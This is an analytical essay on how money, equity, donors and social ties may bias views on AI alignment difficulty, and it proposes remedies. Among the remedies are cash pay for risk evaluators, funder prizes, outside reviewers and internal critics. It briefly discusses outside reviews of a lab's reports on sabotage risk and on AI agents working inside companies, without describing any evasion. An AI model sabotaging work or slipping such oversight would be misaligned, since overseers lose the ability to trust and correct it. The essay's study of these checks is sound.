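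Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists with stakes of their own. The technology newsletter Disconnect pointed out that Andreessen's optimism could raise the value of AI companies. His firm also backs Leading the Future, a political group that planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect supporters of lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

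Anthropic has spent less on politics, though Anthropic (2026) reports giving $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and says the group may not use the money to influence elections. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports safeguards. Dismissing what people say about AI because they have a financial stake would mean dismissing nearly everyone in this argument.

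### What a pay cut shows

Safety researchers accused of greed can fairly reply that many of them could earn more elsewhere and that some give away what they do earn. A technical researcher who chose a nonprofit over Anthropic a few years ago may have given up shares now worth $10 million or more. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* mentions an AI safety researcher who reported donating $129,000 in one year to political efforts on AI safety, more than his income that year.

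This reply is less convincing for people without technical skills, such as campaigners and policy writers, not all of whom the labs would have hired. It is also becoming less true, because Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to consider larger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for talent.

The second reply is that many people held these beliefs before they could earn money from them. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the organisation became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, when outsiders found the subject very strange. Nobody would have chosen it then as an easy way to get rich. But the field has grown so fast that this defence applies to only a minority of its members. If staff numbers had risen in line with Coefficient's spending, people who were in the field in 2024 would make up about a sixth of it in 2026. The real share is probably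 higher, since much of the new money pays for computing power and better salaries, but many of today's researchers joined when the field was already well funded.

Neither reply addresses selection, and the first makes it look more important, because a large pay cut deters everyone except the most worried people. In the threshold model described earlier, the correction for temperament grows as the share of people who join shrinks. A group whose members have all given up a great deal may therefore be completely sincere and still need a larger correction than a well-paid group.

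One problem with the second reply is that a belief can become part of someone's identity. Someone who defended an unpopular belief for ten years has probably made friends and built a reputation through it, and would find it painful to give up. Berger told Smith that Coefficient's early bets on AI safety "look quite prescient". He may be right, but pride in having been right early can make people less likely to notice later evidence against their view.

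Status is harder to assess because a researcher can gain it in several ways. A safety researcher may get into the newspapers by making an alarming prediction or by announcing that things are going better than expected. In a small field, though, the opinions of colleagues, including lab employees, probably matter more than the public's. Nearly 30 Anthropic staff registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. A nonprofit researcher who wants these colleagues' respect would do best to be worried but not to treat Anthropic as the enemy.

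Berger came to the organisation to research global health and was a bit sceptical of its focus on AI, so he is an exception to the idea that people join only because they are already worried. His view changed while he worked there. His colleagues, the progress of AI, or both may have changed it.

### When donors prefer moderate pessimism

Much of the funding rewards a belief that alignment is difficult but solvable, whereas Andreessen assumes that funders reward alarm. People who pay for alignment research need to think it might work. Irving puts the chance of doom at about 50%, which is close to the level at which an extra unit of research does the most good if misalignment is the main danger. He may well have reached that estimate for good reasons, but someone who put the chance at 99% would have found it harder to argue for $160 million of research.

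Groups that think alignment is nearly impossible, or that want development to stop, complain that they get too little money. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Others expect donations from Anthropic staff to have the same bias. One commenter on an effective altruism forum predicted that these donations would go overwhelmingly to people who assume that alignment is solvable within a few years, given enough talent and money, and that researchers who consider Anthropic as reckless as its competitors would lose out.

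Some of this has less sinister explanations. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't pay for political campaigns and faces severe limits on supporting lobbying groups. It would fund little of that work even if everyone there agreed with Elmore. By early 2025 it had also stopped supporting several kinds of organisation, including the pessimistic Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the forum LessWrong, but also many think tanks that were Republican-leaning or based outside the United States. That looks more like caution about reputation than hostility to pessimists. Elmore's organisation would also benefit if Coefficient changed its mind.

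Whatever the reason, an organisation that tests models or researches alignment can hire twenty people, while one that campaigns for a halt may have to manage with three. Outsiders who count researchers would then find mostly people with middling views on how hard alignment is, even if the donors had changed nobody's mind.

Crozier (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, saying that the company's allies back organisations that warn about AI. Critics therefore accuse people close to Anthropic both of funding such groups and of withholding money from them, in each case to benefit the company. These accusations are compatible only if Anthropic gains from a moderate amount of worry about AI. It possibly does, since moderate worry could make customers and governments value a careful company without leading to its closure.

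### Karnofsky's disclosures

Holden Karnofsky has one of the most complicated conflicts of interest in the field and has written about it at length. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined OpenAI's board as part of a deal that included a $30 million grant. He is married to Daniela Amodei, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Anthropic and is its president. According to Fortune (2025), he was once her brother Dario's roommate.

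Karnofsky disclosed that his wife owned equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic. She had pledged to give away 80% of her Anthropic shares, but the pledge was not legally binding and didn't cover her OpenAI shares. He said he often opened meetings by mentioning this conflict of interest. But he once left out the OpenAI shares until readers raised the subject, and he has declined to say how much the Anthropic stake is worth. At the share price when Anthropic went public, a co-founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion.

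In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for a think tank, partly because people were unsure whether he still influenced grants, which was a problem because he was married to Anthropic's president. A commenter asked whether the conflict was even more alarming in a job that might affect national policy, since Karnofsky could be among the ten people who would personally lose most from a pause in AI development. He replied that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried voting rights that affected how Anthropic was run. He also thought selling them would make little difference, because he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company while married to its president, even if she owned none of it.

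He also said he had publicly expressed support for a global pause if the choice were entirely his, and that almost everything he advocated would reduce the value of the shares if it had any effect. These statements are better evidence than a general assurance of good faith because readers can compare them with what he did later. By February 2025 he was working at Anthropic, where he led the revision of its safety policy published in February 2026. Critics said the revision had dropped a commitment to pause under certain conditions. When he explained the revision, he argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down.

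Critics treat that argument as motivated reasoning. It is at least convenient for him, but it doesn't contradict what he said in 2024. Someone can want the whole world to pause and also think that one company would achieve little by pausing alone. We can't tell from the disclosures whether he would have found the second belief as persuasive if he had married someone else. He has conceded that the conflict could be affecting his views. He objects only when people infer his opinion on a particular issue from his marriage, which he says has led them to wrong conclusions more than once.

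### Whether grantees hold back

No study seems to have tested whether money from Anthropic's staff changes what safety groups say. The revised policy recommends that outside bodies with no financial interest in the company review its safety claims, but Karnofsky himself has pointed out that many employees belong to the same social circles as potential reviewers and could become major donors to them.

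Safety groups differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their employees. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has said it has never accepted payment from the leading labs for running evaluations. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does take money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from lab employees as of March 2026. The lack of a published policy doesn't mean they have taken such gifts or softened their positions in return.

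Events around Anthropic's stock market listing are some evidence against a general silence among the company's critics. The listing made billions of dollars in donations possible, so if people were trying to stay on good terms with future donors, they should have criticised the company less as the listing approached. Nolan reports that prominent safety figures who had once been sympathetic instead broke with the company openly. Steven Adler told her that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". But the people who speak to reporters may be those who never expected a grant, and one can't interview the people who decided to say nothing. It would be more informative to compare what the same organisations published about Anthropic before and after they received money from its staff.

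One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has made predictions that could be checked by about 2031. If Anthropic's money is distorting the field, it should make up more than 40% of funding for safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI should grow more slowly than average. METR should also grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it gets funding from governments or other sources outside the industry. Slow growth among groups that favour binding limits could have another cause, however, because the law already makes it hard for foundations to support lobbying. The predictions are also only about funding, and a group whose budget shrinks may still say what it thinks.

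The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 might offer a cleaner test of whether salaries affect beliefs. FTX had promised grants to many safety projects through its charitable fund. Its collapse had nothing to do with alignment, so people who lost their funding should have stayed as worried as people who kept theirs. If those who lost it became noticeably less worried, that would suggest the funding had been sustaining their worry. Nobody appears to have made this comparison, and four years later it would have to rely on old blog posts and people's memories.

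### Bengio, Hinton and the founders of Mechanize

Advocates on both sides like to cite people who changed camp, because a person who gives something up for a belief seems more trustworthy. The case for trusting them depends on whether the belief came before the new job. It seems to have come first in three of the best-known cases, at least for those whose earlier views are public.

| | Change of view | Change of job |
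|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Early 2023 | Founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe AI, in June 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Early 2023 | Left Google in May 2023 |
| Founders of Mechanize | By October 2023 for one of the three | Left Epoch AI and founded the company in April 2025 |

Bengio and Hinton pioneered deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In a 2023 essay on his website, Bengio wrote that he had known the arguments about AI risk for years without taking them to heart. He thought that researchers, including himself, find it hard to accept that work they feel good about could do terrible harm. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led him to reconsider, and by March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a pause.

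Bengio's account is a rare first-hand description of motivated reasoning, but he diagnosed it only after he had changed his mind. People seldom find such motives behind beliefs they still hold. He may also be too hard on his earlier self. He used to think human-level AI was probably decades away, then came to think it might take as little as five years. Someone who thought it was decades away could reasonably have put alignment aside. His change of mind was at least partly about how soon alignment would matter, not how hard it was.

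LawZero launched two years later with about $30 million from donors, including Open Philanthropy. That money can't have caused a belief he already held, but it could make the belief harder to abandon now, as could his role as one of the world's most prominent voices on the subject.

Hinton told reporters that he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. In the months before, he had come to suspect that digital systems might learn better than brains, partly because many copies of a model can share what each has learned. He had previously thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. His view changed while Google was still paying him, which counts against the idea that an employer's money makes such a change impossible. He was 75, though, and said that he was ready to retire anyway,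 so he gave up much less than a young researcher would have. Leaving mainly changed what he felt free to say, so anyone who judged Google's staff by their public statements in April 2023 would have missed one of its most worried members.

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett moved in the other direction. They left Epoch AI, which Open Philanthropy largely funded, to found Mechanize, a company that sells training environments for AI agents and aims eventually to automate all work. Some people in AI safety saw this as a betrayal. But Barnett had argued on LessWrong in October 2023 that GPT-4's grasp of human values should make people more optimistic about one part of the alignment problem. That was 18 months before he had a company to profit from such optimism, and he was then working at Epoch, where a funder worried about AI was paying for his research.

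That is some of the better evidence that safety funding doesn't simply make people pessimistic. The order of events is less clear for the other two founders. Erdil was publicly sceptical, but mostly about how quickly AI would transform the economy, not about how hard alignment is. All three now have equity that could make them more optimistic than they were before, and the order of events can't rule that out. Joe Carlsmith made a similar move, but it is easier to judge because he wrote down his views in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* before he started.

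### Converts who make the news

These three cases are famous because they are unusual. Reporters write about an eminent scientist who comes to fear his own invention, or safety researchers who leave to automate everyone's job, but not about a researcher who became slightly less worried and now works on payment software. Suppose 50 researchers become much more worried about alignment and 50 become much less worried, and the press covers one in five of the first group and one in fifty of the second. The public will hear of ten people who became more worried and one who became less worried, although the field's overall opinion has not changed.

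Advocates also affect which cases become well known by repeating the ones that help them. Those who want more caution mention Hinton and Bengio far more often than Barnett. People also notice a change of mind more readily when it comes with a change of job. Someone whose views shifted in an employer's favour after they took a job usually has no resignation to announce, and may not realise their views have changed. The well-known cases will therefore include too few people whose beliefs followed their interests.

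A list drawn up for some other purpose avoids part of this problem. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award. By the middle of 2023 Hinton and Bengio had become alarmed, while LeCun still dismissed the danger. Google employed Hinton and Facebook's parent company employed LeCun, so working for a large technology company doesn't explain why they disagreed. Three people are too few to generalise from, but a researcher could use a longer list, such as everyone who published at a particular machine-learning conference in 2018, to find out how many changed their minds and whether they did so before or after changing jobs.

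## Proposed checks against bias and whether they work

Geoffrey Hinton could speak freely about AI partly because he was ready to retire, but most researchers need to keep working. Proposed checks against bias try to change these researchers' incentives or how they weigh evidence, or give part of the judgement to somebody else.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

The simplest proposal comes from Adam Scholl, who argues in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) that AI companies should use cash instead of equity to pay the employees who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. Nearly all employees at these companies, including those evaluators, receive a large part of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. Evaluators could therefore lose a great deal of money by raising the alarm. Scholl suspects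 that alignment is hard, but thinks paying evaluators in equity is a far more basic mistake.

An evaluator who holds $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 by recommending a delay that cut the share price by 10%, while one paid in cash would lose nothing directly. The average Anthropic employee's stake was about 22 times as large as this at the price when the company went public.

Ordinary price movements can be much larger than a loss of this size. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion nine days later. A fall to $1 trillion would have cost someone with $2 million in shares about $860,000, even with no safety decision. An evaluator might therefore give little thought to the cost of a short delay. But a recommendation to stop training new models could wipe out most of the stake.

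The main objection in the discussion of Scholl's post was that a warning is more credible when it costs the speaker money. Whether this is a reason to let evaluators hold equity depends on how many warnings equity discourages. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and evaluators behave as in the first two rows of this table, which contain invented numbers. The other two rows are calculated from these assumptions.

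| | Evaluator paid in cash | Evaluator with equity |
|---|---|---|
| Warns about a dangerous model | 90% of the time | 60% of the time |
| Warns about a safe model | 10% of the time | 5% of the time |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 50% | 57% |
| Chance of danger after an all-clear | 1.2% | 4.5% |

Equity makes a warning slightly more believable here, but it makes an all-clear nearly four times as likely to be wrong. Evaluators presumably approve most models, so companies and the public rely mainly on the all-clears. If equity discouraged fewer warnings, the all-clears would be more reliable but the warnings would be less believable, because a warning that costs the evaluator money carries extra weight only if the loss would have kept some evaluators quiet.

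People can also resign to show that their warnings are sincere. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation, though he still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Fortune (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who presumably hold shares, then publicly supported some of what he had said. An evaluator paid in cash could also resign in protest, but would usually give up less.

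Equity might also make colleagues more willing to listen to an evaluator. They may accept a costly delay more readily from someone who loses money alongside them than from someone they see as belonging to a rival camp. One commenter replied that a company should act on the estimate of risk, preferably under rules fixed in advance, regardless of how loyal the evaluator seems. The person who had raised the objection agreed in principle and, though they didn't expect any company to work that well, still favoured cash over equity.

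Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity would probably remove only part of their bias. Their colleagues would still influence them, and those who fear dismissal would still have a salary to lose. This is a reason to combine the change with other measures rather than keep the equity.

Replacing equity with cash would also be expensive if labs did it for many staff. One commenter estimated that mid-level staff at large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would cost around $600 million more a year. But few of them evaluate risks, and doing the same for 50 evaluators would cost about $30 million a year. By comparison, Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand.

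Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts assess the risks and draft a report, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development can go ahead. Even if every expert were paid only in cash, Amodei would still help make those decisions while owning billions of dollars in shares.

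No major lab appears to have adopted Scholl's proposal by late 2026, though companies publish little about how they pay particular teams. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, whose job is to reduce harms from its technology, at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to Fortune (2025). Outside organisations come closer to what Scholl wants. METR, a nonprofit, offers base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, according to its *Careers* page, but it has no shares to match the equity a lab would add.

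### Selling, pledging and disclosing shares

Employees can also remove their own conflict of interest by refusing shares or selling them. Selling takes time at Anthropic. If the evaluator with $2 million in shares sold 10% on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reported its 2026 earnings, $1.1 million would remain, and a 10% fall in the share price would still cost the evaluator $110,000. Refusing shares means giving up money that could have supported a family or gone to charity. Voluntary divestment also has a selection problem, because the people most willing to give up their shares are probably those least influenced by money.

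A binding pledge to charity reduces the personal loss, but Anthropic's matching donations can leave more money dependent on the share price than before. The charities could limit this by selling the shares as soon as they receive them.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, links to its approach to conflicts of interest from blog posts such as Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Disclosure is meant to change how much readers trust a claim, not what the writer believes, and in the coin-jar experiment it led advisers to exaggerate more. Disclosures would be more useful if they gave the rough size of the stake, since shares worth a lifetime's pay call for more caution than shares worth a month's pay.

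Companies can instead try to hire people who care less about money, as Anthropic does with its interview question about the stock falling to zero. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei has worried that AI workers put money before mission. But candidates answer before they own any shares, and their feelings may change once the shares are worth millions.

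### Exercises for individuals

Listing the weaknesses in one's own case is the best-tested exercise, though it did not help practising lawyers. It is meant to counter people's tendency to check unwelcome evidence more carefully than welcome evidence. Alignment researchers already know the usual objections, so they might gain more from a different exercise, which would take perhaps a day. They would choose the step their conclusion depends on most, write the best case that it is wrong, and ask someone who believes it is wrong what the case leaves out.

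Researchers can also say in advance what evidence would change their minds, which makes it harder to explain the evidence away later. Doing so also exposes a common inconsistency. A person's present credence should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a researcher has a 60% credence that alignment research will fail to succeed in time, and says that one particular breakthrough would lower it to 40%. If the breakthrough has a 30% chance of happening by next year, the researcher's credence without it, c, must satisfy

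0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × c = 60%

Suppose a researcher is 60% confident that alignment is hard, sees a 30% chance of a breakthrough, and would drop to 40% if it happened. To be consistent, they should rise to about 69% if it doesn't happen. If they would instead stay at 60%, they should already be at 54%. Optimists can make the same mistake by treating each failed test as a small setback and each passed test as no more than they expected.

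The participants in the adversarial collaboration tried something similar when they looked for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030, but most of the answers would have changed their views very little. Good tests are hard to find because the disagreement is mainly about systems nobody has built. Researchers can also decide afterwards that the test wasn't the one they had in mind, so it helps to let someone else judge the result.

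Another exercise, which the economist Bryan Caplan called an ideological Turing test, checks whether people understand a view they reject. For example, an optimist about alignment answers questions as a pessimist would. Pessimists then read those answers alongside genuine ones, without knowing who wrote which, and try to identify the optimist's. Judges who guess at random between a real and a fake answer 20 times will get about 10 right on average, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time. A score near 10 suggests that the optimist understands the other side, or at least can imitate it.

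The adversarial collaboration was less strict, because the participants knew who had written each summary. A blind test judged by the concerned group might have revealed that the sceptics' summary left out an important claim. But even a perfect score would not show that someone gives the other side's arguments enough weight. The sceptics studied those arguments for 80 hours and mostly stayed unconvinced. The test also needs willing judges from the opposing camp and takes a lot of organising.

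If researchers publish their views before taking a job, other people can see how those views change, though this doesn't prevent bias. Carlsmith did this before he joined Anthropic, but a precise probability written down before any job offer would be more useful. But people who have stated their views publicly may resist good evidence from new colleagues because they like to seem consistent. Leaving a sealed copy with a friend would record the same views with less pressure to stick to them.

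### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Funders can pay for arguments against their own beliefs. This is meant to counter both the shortage of well-developed arguments against a group's shared beliefs and a funder's attachment to causes it has already supported. The most ambitious attempt was a prize announced in September 2022 by the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by FTX. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved one of the fund's credences to a threshold set in advance.

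| Claim | Fund's credence | Thresholds for a $500,000 prize |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI will arrive by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI will arrive by January 2100 | 60% | 30% |

The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving either of the first two credences below 3% or above 75%. Optimists about alignment had the easier target, because moving the first credence from 15% to 3% means dividing the odds by 5.7, while moving it to 75% means multiplying them by 17. The credences belonged to Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, and his colleagues did not necessarily share them.

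Beckstead and his colleagues acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake. They arranged for a panel of superforecasters to read some entries independently. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, the entrant would still get at least $200,000. One reader objected that the contest encouraged people to disagree with the fund, although an analysis confirming its estimates could also help it spend more confidently. The fund did offer smaller prizes for work that did not change its estimates.

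FTX filed for bankruptcy before the December deadline, so nobody found out whether the thresholds would have worked. Beckstead, who had resigned with the rest of the team, thought it very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize.

Open Philanthropy did complete its contest in 2023, and Coefficient Giving reports that the contest attracted 135 entries. Most of the six winning essays argued that dangerous AI was less likely or further away than the funder thought. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. A third-place prize went to an essay arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

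The judges had been looking for good challenges to Open Philanthropy's views, and some essays won because they argued clearly for conclusions the judges rejected. Some readers nevertheless took the list of winners as a sign that Open Philanthropy had become less worried. The staff member who said the essays had not changed the judges' views much also warned against treating the organisation as having a single view. The panellists' credences in an existential catastrophe, assuming AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

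This result is hard to interpret, because judges would also have changed their minds very little if the essays had been weak. An outside panel like the Future Fund's could have helped distinguish weak essays from stubborn judges. Open Philanthropy could also have published each judge's credence before and after reading the finalists, which would have taken very little effort but caused some embarrassment.

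Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the funder was wrong in the other direction. In a piece read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), he says he believes that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had badly estimated when powerful AI would arrive and how likely it was to bring ruin, and that these estimates controlled funding. He adds that he still needs to check this belief. The contest did little to test his complaint, because most of its winners were less worried than the funder.

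### Reviewers without a stake

Anthropic has detailed rules about who may serve as an external reviewer of its risk reports. The reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and anyone above them may not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and those above them also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The rules do not exclude friends, or organisations that hope for donations from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's policy sets no similar rule for the internal experts who draft the reports.

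Anthropic must get a full outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. According to Anthropic (2026), in April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not request a review for the August 2026 report, and he thinks it should next time.

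METR (2026) found mistakes in a February 2026 report by Anthropic, which argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable one, automating research. METR concluded that the report's evidence did not support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey with too few participants and answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the claim based on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

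METR's review is a good example of judging an argument separately from its conclusion. It is weaker evidence on whether outside review corrects beliefs about alignment difficulty, because METR was assessing what an existing model could do, and it agreed with Anthropic about that.

Other companies have tried outside assessment too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The main weakness of such reviews is that they depend on the companies' cooperation, and a lab could stop inviting a reviewer who found too many faults. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company will let evaluators work inside it even if its rivals don't.

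### Critics on the payroll

Internal critics have more information than outsiders, but they usually own shares in the company. Anthropic's policy is to ask staff to identify weaknesses in each draft risk report. Their comments go to the chief executive before he approves the report, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees receive the final version without redactions, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

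METR says that when it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also gave it a draft of an internal "stress-testing" review and answered more than two dozen questions. Sharing internal criticism lets outsiders check whether the critics were too gentle with their employer.

The experiments on debaters suggest that a company could use role-induced bias. Someone who spends a few weeks attacking a safety argument will probably end up thinking it is weaker than they otherwise would, which could offset the opposite bias in the people who wrote it. But colleagues may discount objections from someone whose job is to object, and executives can cite the critics' work as a safeguard while ignoring their objections. A record of which objections changed a decision would show whether the critics had any influence.

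Anthropic has used an AI model to critique one of its own draft risk reports. It gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review took 24 minutes and began with a conflict-of-interest disclosure, because a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's own assessment. The model has no financial stake in the company, but Anthropic trained it. Such reports are partly about whether people can trust these models, so the model's approval can't settle that question.

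### One researcher at 60%

A safety researcher at a nonprofit might have a 60% credence that alignment research will not succeed in time. The researcher first defines "in time", for example as before any company deploys AI systems far more capable than people. Otherwise, the credence might later change only because the definition did. The researcher then goes back over the evidence, starting from odds of 1.5 to 1. The findings in the table are invented.

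| Step | Finding | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the evidence is independent | Three alarming papers had each multiplied the odds by 1.3, but two of them reused data from the first | 47% |
| Recheck a dismissed result by the standard applied to alarming ones | The result was sound and should have divided the odds by 1.2 | 43% |
| Ask people in both camps about missed evidence | A discouraging result multiplies the odds by 1.25 | 48% |
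| Consider who pays the researcher | The donors prefer to fund people who think alignment is hard but solvable | 48%, held less firmly |
| Consider friends' opinions | Nearly all of them are worried about AI | 48%, held less firmly |

The first three steps change the researcher's estimate because each concerns the strength of particular evidence. The last two only give the researcher reason to suspect a mistake. The donors' preference doesn't show which way the mistake would go, because wanting to seem both worried and useful could have lowered someone's estimate from 80% or raised it from 20%.

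In practice, holding a credence less firmly means being more ready to change it when new evidence arrives. If the credence is near 50%, the number itself hardly changes. Suppose the researcher thinks an unknown bias could have moved the log-odds by 1.5 in either direction. The two possibilities are then 17% and 81%, which average 49%. For a person at 2%, the same doubt gives 0.5% and 8%, which average about 4%. A person at 98% would come down to about 96%. Doubting one's own judgement therefore matters most for very confident optimists and pessimists. The Next Web says that, in the report Claude reviewed, Anthropic raised one of its risk estimates to reflect uncertainty, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

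Researchers can correct for some suspected biases by measuring them. If events that a researcher called 60% likely in past forecasts about AI happened only 45% of the time, those estimates were too high by about 15 percentage points, though skill on short-term questions may not carry over to judging how hard alignment is. An old record might also show that the researcher's credence was 40% before joining the nonprofit. If no evidence explains the rise, the researcher has reason to move part of the way back. Correcting for self-selection is harder because it requires estimating how much temperament contributed to the belief, which few people could do for themselves.

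A lab engineer with a 5% credence could use the same procedure. The engineer might first ask whether several encouraging tests all used the same model, and whether anyone had looked as hard for flaws in those tests as in the discouraging ones.

### Correcting too much

The researcher could instead have cut the estimate from 60% to 30% on the grounds that safety researchers are all biased towards pessimism. That would have subtracted 1.25 from the log-odds, more than four times the gap on factual questions between debaters on opposite sides. If bias had added 0.3 to the log-odds, an unbiased estimate would have been 53%, and the cut would have increased the error from 7 percentage points to 23.

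If a safety researcher lowers an estimate from 60% to 48% to offset the bias of safety researchers, readers who see only the 48% may subtract for the same bias again. Publishing the original estimate and the reasons for the change would let them avoid this. A lab employee anxious to show independence could also overcorrect by exaggerating the danger from the company's models.

Accusations of bias are most useful when a claim depends on trust. Readers have good reason to discount a lab's account of tests that nobody else can see, or a campaigner's account of worries that insiders share in private. But people often use such accusations to avoid an argument they could examine. Anyone with Anthropic's survey data can count the answers, so METR's finding that the company had miscounted one answer would be just as sound if a rival lab had paid for the review.
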